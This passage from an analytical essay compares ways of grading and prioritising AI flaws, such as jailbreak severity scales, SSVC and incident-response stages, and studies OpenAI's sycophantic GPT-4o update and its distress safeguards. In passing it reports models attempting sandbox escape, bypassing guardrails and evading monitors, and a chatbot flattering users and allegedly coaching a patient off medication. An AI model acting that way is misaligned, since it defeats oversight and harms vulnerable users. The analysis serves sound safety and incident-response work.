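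Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* goes further, advising other organisations to weight severity by the field in which people use the system, who is affected and what the content is. Its example is that wrong medical guidance is a fundamentally different risk from wrong trivia. Microsoft's staff may well make such distinctions when they handle an incident, but an outside researcher can't look up the resulting severity in advance, as they can for prompt injection.

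### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after a reported jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5 going offline for several weeks. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a shared standard would help developers sort new findings, launch capable models more safely, and tell governments how much risk a jailbreak poses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to write it.

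Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses the output. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to separate the model's good answers from its bad ones.
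- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different kinds of skill. If it takes an expert in language models to reproduce a jailbreak, its ease of weaponisation is low. The same jailbreak could still have a high capability gain if it gives a professional hacker something they could not have made themselves.

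Graders add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, so averaging or adding the levels would be misleading. If each level were four times as serious as the one below, for example, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 64 at CJS-1.

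The calculated level is a minimum, which graders can use their judgement to raise but not to lower. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; it becomes much worse in combination with other open findings; or nobody can mitigate it in the near term. The NRC's staff similarly gave a doubtful issue the highest reasonable rank. A minimum makes it harder for a developer under commercial pressure to argue for a lower grade at the end, but does less to stop the developer from choosing low scores on the four axes, which also takes judgement.

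### A grade that falls without a repair

Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how the scale treats capability gain. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a lot and the jailbreak would have had a high grade. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

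This makes sense for a developer deciding how to assign its staff, because fixing the second jailbreak would take almost nothing away from attackers. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly exclude reports of potentially harmful uses that are "already possible with other tools", such as finding flaws that public analysis software can find.

However, the principle could leave a dangerous ability available everywhere. Suppose one jailbreak works on models from three developers. If each developer counts the other two models as tools that attackers already have, each can grade the jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers would lose the ability if all three fixed it. Developers could avoid this by excluding from the comparison any rival model with the same unfixed flaw. Models can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published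 in July 2026 by the testing organisation FAR.AI, describes a test that ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest.

Grades can also rise suddenly. A technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, then gets the maximum score once somebody posts it online. The grade reasonably describes today's risk, but ranking by it has the same weakness as Smith's rule when a secret flaw may leak. Graders could reduce this problem by also recording the grade the jailbreak would have if it became public.

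### Flaws with no quick remedy

Anthropic's third reason for raising a grade appears to conflict with ranking fixes by benefit per unit of repair time. Graders may raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits something basic about the model and will take a long time to patch, whereas Smith's rule ranks a flaw lower the longer it takes to repair.

Suppose two jailbreaks each cause 6 units of harm a week. One takes a week to fix. The other takes 12 weeks, and no filter helps in the meantime. Their ratios of weekly harm to repair time are 6 and 0.5, so the quick fix goes first under Smith's rule. The repairs then finish in weeks 1 and 13, and the total harm is (6 × 1) + (6 × 13) = 84 units. If the team starts with the slow one because it has the higher grade, the repairs finish in weeks 12 and 13, and the total is (6 × 12) + (6 × 13) = 150 units.

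The slow jailbreak's higher grade is still useful for decisions other than repair order. The slow jailbreak will cause at least 72 units of harm even if the team starts on it today, compared with 6 for the quick one. That is a reason to restrict access to the model, withdraw the affected feature or warn the government, and most of these steps don't need the people who repair models. Because the CJS level alone is a poor guide to repair order, a developer could use it to decide what to restrict and whom to tell, and use Smith's rule to decide what the repair team does next.

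### A decision tree that gives an action

A grade like "High" doesn't specify what staff should do. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs of software flaws, developed a method for deciding this, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It has different decision trees for different organisations. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* contains the tree for suppliers, the companies that write the software and have to produce the patch.

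A supplier answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The answer is "active" if real attackers are using it, "public PoC" (proof of concept) if a demonstration or well-known method exists, and "none" otherwise.
- How useful is it to an attacker? This depends on whether the attacker can automate the attack and whether each target holds a little of value or a lot.
- How much control does it give? The answer is "total" or "partial". A small random chance of total control counts as partial, which would cover an attack on an AI model that rarely works.
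- Does it affect public safety? Anything more than a negligible effect counts as significant.

The answers lead to one of four actions. "Defer" means the supplier does not work on a patch for now, and "scheduled" means it builds one during normal maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means it takes people off other projects to build the patch. "Immediate" means it uses every available resource, with help from other parts of the organisation if necessary.

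Take a prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak its user's messages. Suppose that attackers could automate it, that each mailbox holds little of value to them, and that it gives them only partial control. The action then depends on who is using the flaw and whether it threatens public safety:

| Exploitation | Negligible effect on public safety | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| None known | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
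| Public demonstration | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Attackers are using it | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

If the attack needs no click, Microsoft's tables would grade it Critical in all six cases. The SSVC answer changes with events, so the supplier has to keep checking whether attackers have started exploiting the flaw. Like the CJS scale, SSVC handles secret flaws poorly, because a flaw that nobody has exploited or demonstrated never reaches "immediate", however much harm it could cause.

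SSVC treats each combination of a flaw and a product as a separate job. This suits AI developers, because one jailbreak may work both in a chatbot and in a coding tool that runs on different weights, and fixing one may not fix the other. SSVC's decision tree works less well for faults without an attacker. If a model flattered millions of users, its supplier would still have to answer "none" to the question about exploitation.

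The tree also rates most combinations of answers as urgent. Of the 36 combinations, 13 lead to "immediate", 14 to "out-of-cycle", 8 to "scheduled" and only one to "defer". Real flaws are not spread evenly across the combinations, but a developer whose jailbreaks are mostly public could soon have dozens of urgent fixes to make. CERT/CC acknowledges that some patches need far more work than others but leaves this difference out of the tree. A developer could use SSVC to sort its flaws into the four groups and Smith's rule to order the fixes within each group.

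### Microsoft's three repair stages

Microsoft's guidance on responding to AI incidents gives timeframes for the work. It divides a repair into three stages because a developer can usually block the worst examples of a flaw long before understanding the cause.

The first stage is containment, within an hour of declaring an incident. Staff block inputs known to cause harm, turn on filters or restrict access. Microsoft recommends that every organisation have at least one such measure that it can carry out in that time, without waiting to find the cause. The hour doesn't include the time that the flaw went unnoticed. Microsoft warns that a gap in a classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person sees the first one.

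Over the first 24 hours, staff extend the protection to variants of the problem. They use automated analysis to look for similar cases, since there may be thousands. Over the following days or weeks, they fix the problem at its source by updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the wider system.

Suppose a chatbot is telling parents who ask in Portuguese to give children dangerous doses of a painkiller. In the first hour, the developer blocks Portuguese questions about children's doses. By the next day, its software has searched the logs and found the same mistake in Spanish and for two other medicines, so the developer widens the block. Over the following weeks, it retrains the model, checks the answers in all the affected languages, and removes the block.

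The second stage depends on having logs to search. Many AI systems keep few records to protect users' privacy, and Microsoft advises organisations to decide before an incident how much they will keep. Reviewing harmful outputs for days can also harm the reviewers, who may see violent or exploitative material. Microsoft recommends rotating them and giving them breaks, and accepts that this leaves fewer people working on the repair at any one time.

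Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt to them. A developer might stop too early, after the second stage, when complaints have fallen and other flaws look more urgent. Microsoft addresses this by giving each stage an owner and explicit conditions for starting and finishing it. That should help, although "days or weeks" is a loose target, and OpenAI's GPT-5 update for people in distress took more than eight weeks.

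Each stage ends with a watch period, in which staff monitor the system to see whether the fix is holding. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single successful test proves little. If a flaw still appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers after a fix, the chance that 100 tests all pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Staff would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A product that answers a million such questions a day would produce about a thousand failures on the first day. Monitoring live use can therefore reveal a rare fault much sooner than a small test could, but some users see the failures.

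Microsoft says it uses the three stages itself, but its guidance gives no figures for how often it meets the one-hour and 24-hour targets or how many of its fixes hold through the watch period.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

All of these methods assume that a person has looked at the flaw. That is difficult with as many incidents as OpenAI and Anthropic had to examine in September 2026. Mills reported that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands. The companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a long list. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts.

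Suppose a company has 30,000 incidents and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours, or nearly six months for ten full-time reviewers. If 30 of the incidents are severe and the reviewers work in random order, about 15 of the severe ones would still be unreviewed after three months.

Developers can use software to do a first sort. If it recognised 90% of the grave incidents and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would flag 27 grave incidents and about 600 minor ones, which the ten reviewers could check in less than a week. But three grave incidents would remain among more than 29,000 unflagged ones. If the reviewers then checked 1,000 of those at random, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the three. A developer that relies on automatic sorting should therefore set it to flag too much, at least at first, and test it on incidents that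 people have already graded.

Grouping incidents by cause would help more, but this is harder when the cause is unclear. Microsoft notes that bad behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later training and what the user typed.

The backlog also shows that the scales have no natural grade for a model that misbehaves by itself. The CJS scale measures what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and Microsoft's tables measure what an attacker can do to a victim. Many of the incidents in Mills's report, however, involve models that bypassed guardrails or tried to get around monitors while pursuing a task. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, but he made that judgement without a published scale.

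### The dispute over who should grade

A grade also depends on who gives it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) argue that developers should not be the only judges of flaws in their own systems. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers.

They object that developers often grade reports by rules that researchers never see, and that these rules vary so much that one company might give its top severity rating to a flaw another considers minor. Developers also have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A written record of a serious flaw might also help someone sue them. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, but he finds that developers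 still contest severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee action.

Confidentiality makes this harder to check. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program* accepts reports of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests, from researchers admitted to the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without permission, and OpenAI's programme has similar terms. Secrecy prevents attackers from copying a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But if developers used the CJS approach in these programmes, a confidentiality agreement could also lower a jailbreak's grade, because a secret technique scores 0 for discoverability.

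Anthropic is stricter about timing when it finds flaws in other organisations' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of 7 days for a patch or mitigation when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, with a possible 7 more if the maintainer is working on it. A model may take longer to repair than ordinary software, but a developer could publish a comparable deadline for an interim mitigation, which is usually much quicker than retraining.

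Google keeps jailbreaks out of its reward programme for security researchers. Google (2023) put hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account in scope and jailbreaks in a user's own session out of scope. When Google later launched a separate AI programme, SecurityWeek reported that the company did not consider such a programme the right format for content problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google wants people to report these problems through the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a further reason, that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

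Google's distinction makes sense for most security flaws, where the victim is someone other than the person exploiting the flaw. A user who tricks a chatbot into swearing mainly affects what they see themselves. The distinction makes less sense for instructions on building a weapon, because the victims would be outside the conversation. The argument from long repair times also conflicts with the CJS scale, which can give a jailbreak a higher grade if it has no quick remedy.

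Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that repairs can be faster, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but gave no acknowledgement and no way to describe the technique that produced it. Their criticism of the tools seems stronger, because Google could use a detailed report to build an interim mitigation even if it is right that a durable fix takes years. It could also accept such reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does in its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement.

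In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find objective ways of assessing them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules now and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. Later, they want an outside clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once, much as CERT/CC has done for ordinary software since 1988. Gleave has some interest in the outcome, since his organisation does this kind of testing. A clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for theft, and its graders would know less than the developer about how many people had used a technique. The developer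 could supply those numbers, but the clearinghouse would have to trust them.

Developers have since moved toward a common set of rules. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that it is meant to help organisations find the most serious cyber jailbreaks and prioritise fixes. It resembles Anthropic's draft, with four factors that graders score from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the score for capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0 on that factor. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful and developers should handle it through their ordinary policies.

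The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. A public rubric would let outsiders check a developer's reasoning, partly answering the complaint about secret rules, but developers could still do the grading themselves. The framework also covers only cyberattacks. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still runs the more restrictive kind of programme, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect the difference reflects outside pressure after the Fable 5 affair more than the size of the risk.

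## ChatGPT in 2025: a rollback in days, safeguards over months

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered ChatGPT's users, and removed it within five days. Building safeguards for users in mental distress took most of that year, and the company was still adding to them in 2026. The two problems were related, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can agree with a delusion. OpenAI could undo the April release by going back to an earlier model, but it had no earlier model that handled distress well, so it had to decide what a good answer looked like, train a model to give one, and find a way to measure the result.

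### The April update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose the April version. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Engineers built many candidates, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and used A/B tests to compare how some users reacted to each. Users preferred a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

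Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, much as Microsoft's severity tables are designed around attackers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had to choose between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It went with the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

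The release and the repair took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- On Friday 25 April, it finished. Users started complaining about the flattery right away.
- Over the weekend, staff watched usage data and feedback. By Sunday they had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April, they began a full rollback. It took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable.
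- On Friday 2 May, OpenAI published a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

The prompt change was an interim mitigation, corresponding to the containment stage in Microsoft's guidance. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, relays the old and new prompts as given by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned Goldman that such an instruction might only teach a model to avoid flattery when it would be obvious. This risk mattered less than it would for a permanent fix, because the prompt only had to work for about a day.

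### How the reward signals produced flattery

OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

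An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The two tie when feedback makes up a third. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add ten percentage points to feedback's share would be harmless separately, since either one alone raises it only to 30%, but together they would make training favour flattery.

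The A/B test was badly suited to catching the model's flattery because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the training had gone wrong by giving too much weight to what users liked. A more flattering model would do better in both training and the test. In a commentary on the post-mortem, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers.

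OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised a test for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for interested users, and public notes on even subtle updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

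The new process seems to have had mixed results. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over problems of this kind, but it still released a version of GPT-6 Luna that it soon replaced with a less flattering one.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI could roll the model back because the extra flattery had arrived in a single update, the company still had the weights from before it, and the new version was too recent for many people to depend on it.

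However, the version OpenAI restored, a late-March release that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

The further a developer rolls back a model, the more unrelated improvements it loses. OpenAI went back only far enough to remove the worst of the flattery. That was reasonable if the flattery was mainly an annoyance, but a much worse choice if it was endangering people. In late April OpenAI had little data on which was true. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

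### Early signs of distress

Altman and other executives had received emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore couldn't estimate how much harm this flaw was doing each week.

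OpenAI did have one study, conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This was only a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. The safety researchers had the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea "fell by the wayside" for months.

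OpenAI introduced the reminders on 4 August, more than four months after publishing the study. Nobody knows how much harm they prevent, and it may be very little. But under Smith's rule, a weak fix can still go first if it is quick. Suppose a reminder takes one week to build and prevents 3% of the harm, while retraining the model takes 26 weeks and prevents 65%. The reminder prevents 3% per week of work and the retraining 2.5%, so the reminder should go first. Although doubts about the study were a good reason to expect a small benefit, they were a weaker reason to postpone such a quick fix.

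### The order of the safeguards

OpenAI added its main protections in roughly this order:

| Date | Measure | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Break reminders in long sessions | The app |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 as the new default | The model |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | Settings and alerts |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 update for users in distress | The weights |
| By 27 October 2025 | Sensitive conversations sent to safer models | The router |
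| By 14 May 2026 | Notes on earlier warning signs | The model's training and the information it receives |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | A set of features for younger users |

When OpenAI introduced the reminders, it admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. On 26 August, it also admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when somebody first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke its own rules many messages later. Classifiers had also let through material they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity, so OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds.

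OpenAI said it had planned to share this after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to say more right away. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued the company the same day.

The August post also says that OpenAI worked on acute self-harm first, training its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for it and respond supportively, and turned to other kinds of crisis later. The post gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock, which ChatGPT might treat as play and encourage. Putting self-harm first makes sense given its severity, but it left people with mania or delusions less protected for longer.

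On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days. It covered helping more people in crisis, making emergency services and experts easier to reach, connecting users with people they trust, and protecting teenagers. OpenAI explained the timing only by saying that some of the work would move very quickly and some would take longer. It aimed to launch as much as possible by the end of the year.

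Parental controls came first, within the month OpenAI had promised. A parent links their account to their teenager's by email and can then turn off features such as memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI could build the controls without retraining a model, but they depend on parents knowing about them and setting them up. The tool for naming a trusted contact took longer. The 120 days ended on 31 December, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), dated 27 February, OpenAI said that it would soon introduce the tool for adults.

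Routing is a retrofit because it changes which model answers without changing the models themselves. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast models and reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety rules more consistently and been harder to manipulate. OpenAI therefore planned to send some conversations to a reasoning model when the system detected acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen.

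Routing and parental alerts both depend on detecting signs of a crisis, which are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 conversations show such signs, and a detector catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It flags about 109 conversations, of which about 100 are false positives. If the system sends those 100 to a reasoning model, the users get slower answers and probably suffer no harm. If it sends 100 mistaken alerts to parents, it alarms families and may discourage teenagers from talking about their feelings at all. A developer should therefore require stronger evidence before alerting a parent than before switching models.

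### The October update

The update of 3 October took longer because OpenAI had to define good behaviour before it could train for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps, in which staff mapped the kinds of harm, began measuring them, checked their definitions with outside experts, changed the model and the product, then measured again. Staff also wrote detailed guides to what good and bad answers look like in each kind of conversation. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the safety of ChatGPT's actual answers and advising on the approach.

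OpenAI focused on psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental-health emergencies with intense symptoms. Depression is more common, but the company considered that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. The other two areas of focus were suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, where someone becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

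| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People, out of 800 million weekly users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in poor answers in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in poor answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
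| Good answers in automated tests, August's GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good answers in automated tests, October's GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates of rare events may change a lot as its methods improve. Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people won't show signs of a crisis in any given week, but the share of people who are prone is more relevant than the weekly figures for estimating how many people a flattering model could harm.

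In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, poor answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. Clinicians found a drop of only 39%, even though they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. The two groups of conversations differed, which may explain some of the gap. The results probably also differed because OpenAI trained the model to follow its guides, and the automated grader checked answers against the same guides. The clinicians could use their own judgement, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Their figures are probably the more reliable measure of how much the model improved.

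The reductions in live use are also relative, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the rate of poor answers before the update. A 65% cut would leave 35 of every 100 poor answers. None of these figures measures whether users were better off afterwards.

The retraining had small side effects. OpenAI tested the August and October versions on 13 categories of disallowed content, and the new model did better on all but extremism, where its score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These losses are minor compared with the gains on mental health, but they affect many more people.

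### Long conversations

Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems and more specific in its advice. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August. The company replied that it had made "meaningful improvements", and reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

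OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, describes further training to address the remaining problem and a new retrofit called safety summaries. A separate model writes short factual notes when a conversation contains serious warning signs. If the same person later starts a new chat and asks something that would look harmless by itself, ChatGPT can take the notes into account. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

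In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses rose by 50%. If that is a relative increase, the earlier safeguards succeeded in at most two thirds of the test cases, because a 50% increase on any larger share would exceed 100%. If it means percentage points, they succeeded in at most half. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the test behind the October figure of 95% evidently left out some difficult cases. A developer that reports a high score on its own test should expect a lower score on a harder one.

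The summaries reduce users' privacy because the system has to store notes about their worst moments. The notes can also be inaccurate, which could make ChatGPT unhelpfully cautious with someone who isn't in danger. OpenAI scored them at 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences when it tested them in everyday chats.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

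When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Willison noted that there was no deprecation period. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman said that people's attachment to particular AI models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

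OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months.

This made the distress safeguards harder to apply. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 in October, but users who selected GPT-4o still got the model that the company had said could miss signs of delusion. These users were also the most likely to be attached to it. Routing gave them some protection, but it moved a conversation to a safer model only when the system detected that the conversation was sensitive.

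OpenAI gave its final notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some customers wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 friendlier and let users adjust the models' tone. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, so this could still have meant hundreds of thousands of people. Fortune (2026) reported that during a live podcast with Altman in February, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

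After the retirement, business customers could still use GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it through the API.

Owners can rewrite software that breaks when a model is withdrawn, but OpenAI couldn't give these users an exact substitute without reproducing some of the behaviour it was trying to remove. It therefore made the successor models warmer before removing the old one. This probably made the change easier for users, but it kept a weaker model in service for longer and risked making the new models too agreeable again.

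Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Lawsuits and the dispute over delay

Some critics argue that OpenAI should have acted much earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had tested years before how the company's technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations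 with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died.

Raine's parents say that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, the company had a quick retrofit available while it worked on slower repairs. Self-harm is harder to handle this way, because a person in crisis may be worse off if the chatbot simply stops responding, and recognising a crisis takes more judgement than recognising a song lyric. But blocking only the most dangerous answers and referring the person to a hotline would avoid much of that difficulty.

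OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In court it attributed the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it also said the family's complaint quoted selective parts of his chats that needed more context.

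The number of cases grew in 2026. A California court combined twelve lawsuits in February, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and the plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o was a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight, involving people aged 16 to 48. By August the judge had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

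Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model drew up a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, discontinuing the model doesn't resolve the complaint about delay, because OpenAI had first removed it six months before she died and then made it available again.

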